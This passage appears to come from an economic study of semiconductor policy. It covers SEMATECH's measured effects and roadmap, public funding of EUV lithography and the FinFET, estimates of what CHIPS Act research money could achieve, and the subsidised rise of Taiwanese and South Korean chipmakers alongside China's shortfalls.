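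The estimated saving is larger than SEMATECH's entire budget that year. If it is right, the industry's total research spending fell despite the public money. But as with Japan's consortia, sharing research can produce the same knowledge for less money. Suppose 14 companies each plan to spend $10 million testing the same new machine. If SEMATECH tests it once for $10 million and gives everyone the results, spending falls by $130 million and the companies still learn the same things. Moore said SEMATECH helped companies avoid duplicating work and pursuing approaches that would fail. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields (the share of chips that work) and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year.

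A company might also cut research simply because someone else was paying for part of it, and learn less as a result. Spending figures cannot rule this out, so Irwin and Klenow also looked at other measures of performance:

| Measure | Estimated effect of membership | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in sales per worker, after inflation | Between about −0.4 and +5.8 percentage points a year | Very little, because the figures varied too much from year to year |
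| Investment in plant and equipment | Slightly positive | Too small to distinguish from chance |
| Profit as a share of sales | Up 5–7 percentage points | Probably includes other causes |
| Profit as a share of assets | Up 2–5 percentage points | Less precise than the result for sales |

The increase in profit as a share of sales is at least three times the estimated saving on research, so sharing alone cannot explain it. SEMATECH's early years coincided with a weaker dollar, the 1986 trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors. The regression removes the effects of these changes only if they helped members and non-members equally. Because it compares members with non-members, it would also miss most of the gain if SEMATECH improved a machine that every chipmaker bought.

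### Problems with the estimates

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. The published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. It also overstated one fall a hundredfold, giving 1.04 percentage points instead of about 0.01. After both corrections, the ordinary regression for 1970–93 shows practically no effect on research as a share of sales, but a version that gives larger companies more weight still shows a fall of 1.5 percentage points.

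Another problem was that 12 of the 71 companies in the sample were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors, and ten designed chips but did not make them. When Flamm and Wang kept only the makers of integrated circuits, the weighted estimate was again a fall of about 1.5 points. They also calculated a long-run effect, since companies adjust their research budgets gradually. In this version, about 34 percent of any change carried over into the next year, so an initial cut of 1.5 points would eventually grow to 1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 2.3 points.

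Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates became less precise despite the extra data. Depending on the companies and the method, the estimated effect on members' research spending ranged from a rise of 1.2 percent of sales to a fall of 6.5 percent. Flamm and Wang concluded, with little confidence, that SEMATECH probably reduced this spending somewhat. The evidence does not support a figure as exact as $300 million.

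They also dispute what a fall in total research spending would mean. Shared research can lead companies to do more of their own. For example, two companies might each need to finish the same three preliminary projects before they can develop different products. If the preliminary work is too expensive for one company to do alone, neither will start. If they split the cost, both products may become worth developing, and total research rises even though neither company learns the other's secrets. A subsidy can also be justified even if rivals copy nothing from each other, because an inventor usually cannot charge every customer the full value of an invention. Total research spending is therefore a poor measure of technical progress and of whether the public money was well spent.

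Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. This is closer to what matters because it measures results instead of spending. But the members had never kept consistent records of their benefits, as Flamm and Wang point out, so the calculation relied on companies' survey answers. When a company would not put a number on a benefit, the researchers counted it as zero, which probably made the return too low. The managers who did give numbers may have guessed too high or too low. The study also left out gains to non-members and to the companies and consumers who bought the chips.

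Share prices suggest that companies outside SEMATECH gained too. In a doctoral thesis that Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan examined how the stock market reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares rose strongly for members that made both chips and computer systems, such as IBM. Shares of specialist chipmakers such as Intel changed little, but some non-members seemed to benefit. This pattern fits SEMATECH's work on equipment, which eventually made chips better or cheaper for the companies that used them.

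### Did shared roadmaps make new nodes arrive faster?

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, chipmakers introduced a new process node about every three years. Each node made the smallest features on a chip about 30 percent narrower. A transistor then took up about half as much area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so about twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.

In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a new plan that made shortening this interval a priority, and the US industry published its first national technology roadmap. Chipmakers and their suppliers worked out which technologies each future node would need and when each had to be ready. They also identified the problems most likely to cause delay, so that researchers could focus on them. This planning was useful because the steps of chipmaking depend on one another. A supplier that finishes a new machine before the matching materials and tools are ready may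 have to wait years for its first sales.

New nodes soon began to arrive more quickly, according to *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004). The 1994 roadmap still had three-year intervals between nodes, but the 250 nm node arrived a year ahead of schedule. The 1997 roadmap set a two-year interval before the 180 nm node. The 1999 roadmap, by then international, called for a return to a slower pace, but chipmakers ignored it and introduced the 130 nm node in 2001, two years after 180 nm.

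Companies twice moved faster than the published schedule, which weakens the claim that the roadmap caused the acceleration. The roadmap seems to have followed the industry at least some of the time. Flamm suggests that the targets may still have changed what companies expected of one another. Chipmakers had long kept to the three-year schedule partly because they assumed that their competitors would. When a large group of them announced a faster one, suppliers had good reason to believe it and prepare for it. But Flamm says it may be impossible to separate this effect from the effect of the coordination itself.

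Flamm later became more confident. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) attributes the faster pace to SEMATECH's roadmap and says that coordination apparently sped up innovation for more than a decade. Flamm worked with SEMATECH as a consultant in the 2000s, and so knows it well but is not a fully independent judge.

Competition is probably the best rival explanation. South Korean companies had become major chipmakers by the 1990s and Taiwanese ones were growing fast, so a company that kept to the old schedule risked losing customers. Intel had also fallen behind in manufacturing after it stopped making DRAM in 1985, and it reached the 800 nm node in 1991, three years after the DRAM makers. To catch up, it began introducing nodes every two years while the rest of the industry still took three, and it drew level in 1997, at 250 nm. Catching up therefore explains part of Intel's acceleration,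 but not why it kept the two-year pace after 1997, when it was already at the frontier.

Demand for personal computers also surged in the 1990s, which made it more profitable to bring out better chips early. Flamm's evidence does not show how much of the acceleration came from this demand rather than from competition or the roadmap.

The move to larger wafers is a weaker explanation. A wafer 300 mm across has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so it yields many more chips. In late 1995 SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative (I300I) to prepare for the change. Its 13 members included companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, and it received no public money. Developing all the new machines was likely to cost suppliers more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for 200 mm wafers. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and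 found that the costs outweighed the benefits of being first.

I300I had a budget of only about $24 million a year, so it tested machines and left suppliers to pay for developing them. It also set common standards with Selete, its Japanese counterpart. For instance, the industry had used ten systems for carrying 200 mm wafers between machines, but the two consortia agreed to accept only two for 300 mm wafers. This probably saved suppliers from building many versions of the same machine.

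But 300 mm production came too late to start the two-year cycle. By 1998 companies had postponed their target for high-volume production from 2000 to 2002. According to Ham and colleagues, one reason for the delay was that circuit features were shrinking faster than expected, which let companies fit more chips onto the wafers they already used. Some suppliers had spent $25 million or more on each new machine to meet the original schedule and then found few buyers, which shows that a shared timetable can also lead a whole industry to make the same mistake.

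### What a shorter cycle is worth

Over ten years, a two-year cycle produces five new nodes and a three-year cycle produces 3.3. If each node doubles the number of transistors in a given area, the calculation is:

increase in density = 2^(years ÷ length of cycle)

In practice, density did not always double. Figures that Intel published in 2015 imply that the average area per transistor shrank by 38 percent at each node between 130 nm and 22 nm, which makes density 1.6 times as high. The increase was less than a doubling partly because the wiring between transistors had become more complicated. The table shows both cases, and the fall in cost per transistor if density doubles and the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon stays the same.

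| Over ten years | Three-year cycle | Two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Density, if it doubles at each node | 10 times | 32 times |
| Density, at Intel's average rate | 5 times | 11 times |
| Fall in cost per transistor | 21% a year | 29% a year |
| Cost per transistor at the end | About 1/10 | About 1/32 |

Shortening the cycle by a year therefore makes chips after a decade about 3.2 times as dense as they would be on the longer cycle if each node brings a full doubling, or 2.2 times as dense at Intel's rate. The constant processing cost is a simplification, but Flamm finds it reasonable for the years before the mid-1990s. New nodes made each wafer more expensive to process, but occasional moves to larger wafers offset most of the increase.

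Chip prices fell even faster than the table implies. Flamm estimates that cost should fall by 30 percent a year under a three-year cycle and 41 percent under a two-year one, if we also count designers' success in packing circuits more tightly. But in the late 1990s, the quality-adjusted prices of DRAM and Intel processors fell by more than 60 percent a year. Flamm attributes much of the gap to temporary causes, including fiercer competition and swings in demand. The price falls of those years therefore overstate the effect of the two-year cycle, and they overstate SEMATECH's contribution even more.

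### What happened to the pace later

The two-year cycle lasted until 2014, when Intel introduced its 14 nm node. Intel's next node took about five years. TSMC was reportedly making 10 nm chips for Apple by early 2017, but people in the industry widely regarded these as only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14 nm technology. Intel and other companies reportedly withdrew from the roadmap, and its organisers published the final edition in 2016.

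Some benefits of smaller transistors had faded earlier. Until about 2004, each new node also let processors run at higher speeds, but then the heat became too difficult to remove. On one set of standard tests, the performance of Intel's desktop processors rose 58 percent a year between 1995 and 2000 but only 17 percent a year between 2005 and 2016. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put more processing units on each chip, which helps only when software can split its work into parts that run at the same time. AI training can be split this way far more easily than most desktop software, so higher density remained very useful for AI chips.

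Economists disagree about how much the fall in prices slowed. Flamm reports that the dollar price of DRAM exported from South Korea fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by 2 percent a year until 2016. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that the official US price index for processors has been misleading since the early 2000s. Intel had become slower to cut the prices of older models, and an index that follows each model over time can miss the gain when a better one goes on sale for the same price. Flamm accepts that quality is difficult to measure but still finds a marked slowdown. He thinks that research showing Intel processor prices falling as fast as before probably left out important chip features.

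Intel moved from 250 nm in 1997 to 14 nm in 2014, which was eight nodes in 17 years, or about two years per node. At three years per node, it would have reached 14 nm in 2021. By this rough calculation, SEMATECH's roadmap had advanced Intel's technology by at most seven years by 2014. That limit is generous because it attributes none of the acceleration to competition or demand. If the roadmap was responsible for a tenth of the acceleration, the gain was about eight months. The lead may also have shrunk after 2014. If nodes take longer because smaller transistors are harder to make, the faster industry would have slowed down first, and a slower one would have closed part of the gap.

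## Did public research money produce the technologies in today's leading chips?

SEMATECH mostly improved kinds of machines chipmakers already used. Today's leading AI chips also depend on two technologies that replaced older ones. EUV lithography prints their finest patterns, and most of these chips use FinFETs, transistors built around a thin upright fin of silicon. Public money funded much of the early research on both technologies, and companies paid most of the far larger cost of turning it into products.

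### The early research on EUV

Lithography machines can print finer lines with shorter wavelengths of light. The previous generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors. It makes the light by firing lasers at 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with deep ultraviolet.

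The idea of making chips with extreme ultraviolet light grew out of American research on X-ray microscopes and telescopes in the early 1980s, as VerWey (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at NTT, began to consider it in 1984. In 1986, Kinoshita showed an image made this way at a Japanese physics conference, where few people believed it. That year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories asked the US government to support similar work. A reviewer replied that chipmakers would never need features as small as 100 nm, a size they reached in the early 2000s.

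Government laboratories took up the idea anyway. In 1988 laser fusion scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a complete lithography system, and by the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories and Bell Labs had demonstrated one that made its light with a laser. ASML's *Making EUV* credits William Brinkman of Bell Labs with persuading the Department of Energy to pay for the laboratories' research. From 1994 the department ran a national EUV programme at Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a lithography programme from 1991 to 2005 and estimated that it spent $1 billion on it. The programme covered lithography in general, so that figure is an upper limit on its support for EUV.

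Companies were already contributing to EUV research. NTT and Bell Labs employed some of the field's pioneers, and in 1992 Intel approved $200 million for its own research.

### Who paid to bring EUV into factories?

The Department of Energy ended its programme in the mid-1990s because of budget cuts, just as the research was becoming more expensive. Intel paid to keep the researchers together, then looked for partners. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, was angry at the proposal to back EUV but gave way because Gordon Moore saw no alternative.

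In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed EUV LLC. It agreed to pay the three laboratories $250 million over three years, which covered all their EUV costs (Semiconductor Digest, *Industry funds DOE lithography development*, 1997). In return it received the rights to their EUV inventions, though the government could use them for defence free of charge. EUV was still risky in 1997, when a SEMATECH task force ranked it fourth among the possible successors to deep ultraviolet, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions. The partners later extended the programme to six years (Gwyn and Wurm, *EUV LLC*, 2008), and it produced a working prototype before closing in 2004.

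Governments in Europe and Japan continued to pay for part of the research. In 1998 the European Commission began supporting EUCLIDES, a project led by ASML with the German optics company Zeiss and Oxford Instruments of Britain. It was smaller than the American and Japanese programmes, but gave ASML access to public research institutes in the Netherlands and Germany. ASML joined EUV LLC in 1999, after promising to build a US factory and buy 55 percent of its components from American suppliers. The US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese equipment makers. EUV LLC's former head later said this prevented strong competition in EUV. Conditions attached to public research may therefore have contributed to ASML's current monopoly.

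In 2006 ASML sent its first two prototype EUV machines to research centres instead of chip factories. One went to IMEC, which the government of Flanders had founded in 1984. The other went to a college in Albany, New York, which made the first EUV test chips two years later. IMEC's part in EUV therefore came well after the basic research, when engineers were learning how to use the machine.

The hardest engineering problems remained. The light was too weak, and the masks that carry the circuit pattern had defects. Engineers had meanwhile found ways to keep using deep ultraviolet, which made EUV less urgent. Suppliers quoted $15–20 million for a machine in 2001, but the first pre-production model cost $120 million in 2010. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011.

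ASML was also short of cash, and in 2012 it asked its customers for money. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. They received ASML shares in return, so the $6 billion is not a measure of research spending, but it shows how much they wanted the machines. ASML then offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, an American maker of light sources. ASML shipped a production machine in 2013, and the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. The industry's roadmap had originally called for a new kind of lithography by 2005.

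Public money was probably hardest to replace between about 1988 and 1996. Few companies would pay for EUV while many experts thought it impossible, and the national laboratories had skills in lasers and optics from other government research. Intel agreed to pay for everything in 1997, which shows that industry would support EUV once it looked feasible. But Intel was buying access to more than 100 researchers whom the government had already brought together, and it would have needed years to build such a team itself. By 2012 chipmakers had the money and a strong reason to spend it, so a public grant would have added much less.

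It is unknown how much sooner EUV arrived because of the early public research. NTT and Bell Labs might have continued without it, though more slowly. A later start would probably have delayed production, because engineers needed working prototypes before they could solve the remaining problems.

### The FinFET and its ten-year wait

In a transistor, the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a channel. In older designs, the channel is flat and the gate lies on top. When the channel is very short, this gate can't fully stop the current, and the chip wastes power. In a FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps over it, which gives the gate much better control. At the newest nodes, chipmakers have begun replacing FinFETs with transistors whose gates completely surround the channel.

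In 1997 DARPA asked for proposals for transistors smaller than 25 nm, about a tenth of the size then in production. The industry's 1998 roadmap scheduled 35 nm transistors for 2014 and listed no known way to meet its targets after 2002. O'Reagan and Fleming (2018) interviewed the people involved for *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005*. Jeffrey Bokor, a professor at Berkeley, heard about the programme from the man who ran it, and his colleague Chenming Hu then sketched possible designs. With a third professor, Tsu-Jae King, they won DARPA's support and had built working FinFET transistors by the end of the decade.

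Digh Hisamoto of Hitachi had published a similar transistor design by 1990, before joining the Berkeley team while on leave. IBM and AT&T also applied to DARPA's programme with designs for very small transistors. Another group would therefore probably have developed something like the FinFET eventually, although O'Reagan and Fleming argue that Berkeley's close ties with many companies helped its version succeed.

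Intel announced in 2011 that it would use FinFETs and began selling chips with them in 2012, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. In a profile by IEEE (2020), an engineers' association, Hu says companies waited because the old design "was not broken yet". They could still shrink flat transistors, and had little reason to rebuild their production processes until the transistors approached the size DARPA had chosen. Some of Intel's competitors still considered the change a multibillion-dollar gamble in 2011. The new design helped Intel move from 32 nm to 22 nm while halving power consumption, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future*.

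This long wait limits how much time DARPA's money could have saved. If, without it, another team had built the first good FinFET five years later, in about 2004, Intel would still have had seven years to prepare for production in 2011 and might have met the same date. Companies had no urgent need for the research DARPA funded, so its support was hard to replace in 1997, but others also had time to catch up.

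### Why each doubling takes more research

Chip density continued to double about every two years for decades, but only because companies put far more research into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe this with a simple equation:

growth in chip density = research productivity × effective research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, leaving out work that seemed unrelated to chips. It then divides the total by the average earnings of male college graduates to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while transistor density kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Doubling density in the same amount of time therefore took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971,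 which means research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year.

The figure depends on which spending is counted, and other reasonable choices give increases of 8 to 26 times. Assuming a constant pace is also a simplification, but accounting for the slowdown after 2014 would make the fall in productivity larger.

A commentary on the paper, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objects to treating a constant growth rate as the natural standard. Chips today are tens of millions of times as dense as those from around 1970, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. If productivity is measured by transistors added, researchers have become more productive. But AI developers increase compute by multiples, so the time it takes to double density is a more useful measure for AI.

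The equation gives a simple estimate of what extra research is worth. Suppose governments raised the world's effort by 5 percent, and that the extra work was fully additional and as effective as the rest:

time to double = 2 years ÷ 1.05 = 1.905 years

The doubling would arrive about five weeks early, just as it would if research became 5 percent more productive. The gain is smaller if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues test a version in which results rise with effort to the power of 0.75, which reduces the gain to just under four weeks.

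The lead would also grow by less with each doubling of density. By their estimates, each doubling makes the next one take about 15 percent more effort, so an industry that gets ahead reaches the harder problems sooner. With effort permanently 5 percent higher, the lead after ten years would be about four months, rather than the six months it would be if all five doublings added to it equally. The lead could never exceed nine months. Effort has been growing by about 7 percent a year, so an extra 5 percent puts an industry less than nine months ahead in effort, and its technology can't get further ahead than that.

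### How much research could public money add?

Intel spent $16.0 billion on research and development in 2023, 16 percent of the chip industry's total, according to TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024). The industry therefore spent about $100 billion that year. A similar calculation from I-Connect007's *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022) gives about $81 billion for 2021, so spending was rising quickly and is probably higher now.

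Raising the industry's research spending by 5 percent would take about $5 billion a year. The CHIPS Act's $11 billion for research comes to $2.2 billion a year over five years, or 2.2 percent of what the industry spent in 2023. If all of it funded work that companies would not have done anyway, and that work were as effective as private research, a two-year doubling would arrive 16 days early. If companies would have done half of the work anyway, it would arrive eight days early.

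These figures could be too low. Much of the $100 billion pays for designing products rather than improving manufacturing. If only half went to manufacturing technology, the full public programme would save about a month. Public money can also go to research that companies neglect, as it did with EUV and the FinFET. If each public dollar did as much as five private ones, the original estimate would rise from 16 days to about ten weeks.

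But those two cases stand out because they succeeded, so they do not show that public research is usually so productive. Many other approaches failed. IBM and NTT spent years on X-ray lithography, Nikon backed electron beams until 2005, and the planners of Japan's VLSI Project had also favored electron beams in the 1970s. A fair estimate of the return on public research has to include the cost of the failures.

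### What happened to the CHIPS Act's research money

The US Department of Commerce had spent only $506.8 million of the $11 billion by mid-2026, according to GAO. Most of that went to measurement research at NIST, the department's standards agency. The table shows the main projects.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Status in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natcast | $7.4bn | National Semiconductor Technology Center | Cancelled August 2025 |
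| Semiconductor Research Corporation | $285m | Computer models of chip factories | Cancelled December 2025 |
| Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University | $100m each | Advanced packaging | One cancelled, two under review |
| NIST | $347m spent | Measurement and standards | Continuing |
| xLight | $150m | New light source for EUV | Final award |
| SandboxAQ | $500m | Using AI to develop chipmaking materials | Final award |
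| I-Pulse | $250m | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments | Final award |
| Quantum computing projects | About $2bn | Quantum computing | Nine preliminary awards |
| Seven companies | Up to $874m | Chips and components for AI computing | Letters of intent |

Natcast had 200 member companies and universities. Its plans included an $825 million EUV research centre in New York and a facility in Arizona where members could test new devices before full production. Commerce cancelled the award after the Justice Department, which had earlier considered the arrangement legal, concluded that the government had needed specific permission from Congress to create Natcast. Natcast laid off all its employees in September 2025, and GAO estimates that the change led to the loss of at least two years of planning and $64.1 million in administrative expenses.

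In April 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would run the national centre itself. A month later its officials said they had not yet consulted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are meant to take part under the law. By the same calculation as before, the money spent in the programme's first four years would bring a two-year doubling forward by about one day.

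The new awards mostly support individual companies instead of shared laboratories. The July 2026 letters of intent cover optical links, memory, packaging and new types of processor, according to the Department of Commerce (2026). GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million for equipment that moves data with light, Kepler up to $245 million for AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for machines that help connect several chips. The companies must still pass a formal review. Commerce will receive minority stakes in all seven companies, TrendForce reports.

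Cytera welcomes the change because the money supports small and medium-sized companies working on bottlenecks in AI computing, and could attract private investors. The money could plausibly attract investors to a company whose technology is too risky for them to fund alone. But the government may also prefer companies that look likely to make a profit, which are the most able to raise money elsewhere. The benefits may also spread more slowly, because a company that owns its results has less reason to share them than a laboratory with 200 members.

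### When could this research reach production?

EUV took 33 years from Kinoshita's first image to products on sale, and 13 years from ASML's first prototypes. The FinFET took about 15 years from DARPA's call for proposals. The current projects start from very different points, so neither history gives a precise forecast of how long they will take.

xLight plans to make EUV light with a free-electron laser, which uses a particle accelerator. Its award pays for a prototype in Albany that should provide more power and use energy more efficiently, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*. The Energy Department is supporting another approach. One of three research centres that share $179 million will test a laser that could make EUV light sources about ten times as efficient, as described in insideHPC's *LLNL to Lead Research on Advancing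 Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2025). Either could help sooner than EUV itself did, because chipmakers already have the mirrors, masks and processes that EUV needs. Even so, a new light source has to run almost continuously in a factory, and reliability was one of the problems that held EUV back for years. Volume production before the early 2030s would be fast.

New packaging, optical links and memory that work with existing production lines could arrive in perhaps three to seven years. New materials and transistor designs will probably take ten years or more. AI may speed up the search for them, as SandboxAQ hopes, but chipmakers will still need to test each change on real wafers and show that it works reliably in mass production.

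## How did subsidised latecomers reach the frontier, and did they move it?

Most of the early research on EUV and the FinFET took place in the United States and Japan, which already had strong chip industries. Yet companies in Taiwan and South Korea now make most of the processors and memory that go into AI chips. In the early 1970s, both places did little more than assemble chips for foreign firms. Their governments paid much of the cost of starting their chip industries. China's government has since spent far more, but China has not caught up in leading-edge manufacturing.

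### Taiwan's pilot plant and its spin-offs

In 1974 Taiwan's government set up a public electronics institute, later called ERSO, to build a chip industry. Most Taiwanese companies were too small to take the risk themselves. In 1976 the institute bought a ten-year licence from RCA, an American electronics company, for about $3.5 million, and RCA trained around 40 Taiwanese engineers. The licence covered a process with features about 7,000 nm wide, already behind the best in the industry. RCA was losing interest in chips, which probably made it more willing to sell.

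ERSO's pilot plant opened in 1977, and within months a larger share of its chips worked than at RCA's own factory. The institute went on to develop design software, the masks that carry circuit patterns, and denser chips. Goldberg and colleagues point out in their history of chip policy that the government took on all the risk of this early research by running the plant itself. The government then passed the technology to private industry through licences and new companies, and offered cheap loans, tax breaks and low-cost land to other companies that entered the business.

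The first large spin-off was UMC, in 1980. TSMC followed in 1987 under Morris Chang, who had run the chip business at Texas Instruments. The government paid $100 million for about 48 percent of TSMC. The Dutch company Philips took 27.5 percent and supplied technology, and Taiwanese investors bought the rest, some of them under government pressure. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest.

TSMC started about two generations behind the leading companies. By 2001 it was introducing new nodes within about a year of them, and in 2018 it moved ahead with its 7 nm node while Intel struggled with delays.

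### South Korea's conglomerates

South Korea's chaebol, which are large family-controlled conglomerates, could take much bigger risks than Taiwan's small firms. The government named semiconductors a strategic product in its plan for 1977–81, when income per person was $459 a year, about the same as in Guatemala. It protected the home market and built an industrial estate for chip and computer makers. Samsung and Hyundai also received subsidised credit, according to Bown and Wang.

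In 1976 the South Korean government founded a chip research institute, which later became part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI did some research itself and pushed the chaebol towards more advanced products. It worked on telephone exchanges, for example. The Ministry of Communications, which controlled purchases of telephone equipment, persuaded foreign suppliers such as Ericsson to share technology and train ETRI's staff. ETRI then designed an exchange for countries with large rural populations, and private companies made it.

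From 1986 ETRI coordinated joint research on memory by Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG). The first project, on 4-megabit DRAM, cost about $110 million over three years, and the government paid a little over half. The companies paid for most of their factories and kept building them after memory prices collapsed in the mid-1980s.

They also bought a great deal of American technology. Samsung licensed a DRAM design from Micron, and the three conglomerates formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985. They bought American companies too, partly to get their engineers. Japanese firms shared much less because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

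The 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan also helped by propping up chip prices just as South Korean firms were entering the market. South Korea's share of US chip imports rose from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999. The subsidies therefore do not explain all of South Korea's success.

| | Start of sustained support | Arrival at the frontier | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
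| South Korea | 1976 | 1992, when Samsung led the world in DRAM | 16 years |
| Taiwan | 1974 | 2018, when TSMC led in processors and other logic chips | 44 years |
| China | 1960s; much larger from 2014 | Not yet in leading-edge logic or DRAM | – |

South Korea's entry may have moved the frontier by increasing competition. Competition from Korean and Taiwanese companies is one of the best explanations for the faster arrival of new nodes in the 1990s. Today most of the world's HBM is made by Samsung and by SK Hynix, which grew out of Hyundai's and LG's chip businesses. But without the Korean companies, Japanese companies might have stayed in the memory business and Micron might have grown faster, so the net effect on AI chips is unclear.

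### Did the foundry model depend on Taiwan's subsidy?

TSMC's founding more plausibly moved the frontier, because it changed who could get advanced chips made. Before 1987, a chip designer had to build a factory or rent spare capacity from another chipmaker, which might be a competitor and would usually put its own products first. TSMC made only other companies' designs and could pool their orders. If a factory needs to make 50,000 wafers a month to run efficiently and a typical customer needs 500, then 100 customers can share a factory that none of them could afford alone.

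Fabless companies, which design chips but own no fabs, now earn about a third of the industry's revenue. One of them, Nvidia, was founded in 1993 and moved its main production to TSMC in 1998. TSMC has since made all of Nvidia's leading chips for AI data centres, except the memory. On this argument, a modest investment in TSMC in 1987 made today's AI chips possible.

Bown and Wang go too far in saying that fabless companies probably would not exist without contract manufacturers such as TSMC. Xilinx and several other fabless companies were founded before TSMC. Seiko of Japan made Xilinx's first chips, and SGS-Thomson, a European company that also sold its own designs, made Nvidia's first chips. Lower tariffs and stronger patent protection in the 1990s would have encouraged companies to separate design from manufacturing in any case.

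Singapore's state-owned technology group founded another foundry, Chartered Semiconductor, in 1987, and UMC became a pure foundry in 1995. If TSMC had never existed, one of them would probably have won many of its customers. But both companies also began with public money, so they show only that foundries could have developed without TSMC's subsidy. A purely private foundry would probably have come later, since Intel and Texas Instruments turned down the chance to invest in a foundry.

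A replacement might not have been as good as TSMC. In 2018 UMC gave up developing the most advanced nodes, as did GlobalFoundries, which had absorbed Chartered. Samsung was the only other foundry left at the frontier, and Nvidia used it for many of its gaming chips in 2020. Nvidia estimated in 2023 that its AI chips had become 1,000 times as fast in ten years, and that better manufacturing had contributed a factor of only 2.5, or about 1.36 for each of three nodes. At that rate, if relying on Samsung had left AI chip designers one node behind, their chips would have been about a quarter slower. Losing TSMC's capacity could have mattered more than the slower chips, because it is hard to know how quickly Samsung would have built enough fabs to replace it.

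TSMC's later investment was also far larger than the state's original stake. In 2021 it announced plans to spend $100 billion over three years, or about $90 million a day. Adjusted for inflation, the government's $100 million would have covered less than three days of that spending. Most of the money that took TSMC to the frontier came from its customers, though it could not have won them if nobody had paid to found the company.

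The Taiwanese government's investment in TSMC was hardly a subsidy in the end, because its development fund still owns about 6 percent of the company, a holding worth hundreds of times what the state put in. The government took a risk that private investors had refused. Goldberg and colleagues found no new Taiwanese chip policies between 2010 and 2022, but a law passed in 2023 gives chip companies a tax credit worth 25 percent of their research spending.

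Taiwan's experience is therefore good evidence that public money can have a large effect at the right moment. We can infer little from it about AI in the next few years, because TSMC took 31 years to reach the lead and nobody planned the company with AI in mind. Taiwan's success is also rare. Singapore, for example, backed the same idea in the same year and never reached the frontier.

### Why did China's earlier programmes fail?

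China's government has supported chipmaking since the 1960s. In 1989 it chose five companies to lead the industry, and in the 1990s it started two large programmes, Project 908 and Project 909. Both relied on joint ventures and technology agreements with foreign firms, but the Chinese partners were often too weak to use the technology they received. Under Project 908, for example, the government asked a maker of simple components for consumer electronics to produce advanced communications chips with American technology, according to Sixth Tone, a Chinese magazine. In such cases Chinese managers often handed practical control to the foreign partner.

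China had much more success with foreign technology in other industries. In *Re-Innovation Nation*, Minnich (2022) attributes the difference to bargaining power. The Chinese government often let foreign companies into its market only if they shared technology, for example by forming a joint venture or buying parts locally. Minnich counted 53 such rules in force in 2002 and 339 in 2012. In 2005 the government required wind farms to use at least 70 percent Chinese content, and the Spanish turbine maker Gamesa responded by training more than 500 Chinese suppliers.

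China never imposed sector-wide ownership or local-content rules on chipmakers. In the 2000s, most of the chips it imported went into phones and computers that foreign companies assembled there and then exported. If a chipmaker refused to share technology, its chips could still reach the same buyers in devices assembled elsewhere, while China would lose factories and jobs. Wind turbines, by contrast, stayed in China, so a foreign company that refused to cooperate would lose the sale.

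The size of China's market does not explain the difference. Excluding goods for re-export, China took 3.6 percent of the world's imports of integrated circuits between 2001 and 2008, almost the same as its 3.7 percent share for railway equipment. Yet it introduced an average of nine technology-sharing rules a year for railways and none for chips. Across strategic industries, China was more than twice as likely to introduce such rules where few imports were for re-export as where most were.

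Minnich argues that the complexity of chips doesn't explain why officials held back from demanding the technology, because China made many such demands in aircraft manufacturing, which is also extremely complicated. This argument explains what China demanded, but it explains less convincingly why China fell behind, because the joint ventures of the 1990s did bring in foreign technology and still disappointed officials. Bown and Wang point to China's late start, the small scale of its companies and a shortage of experienced staff. Weak bargaining power was probably one cause among several.

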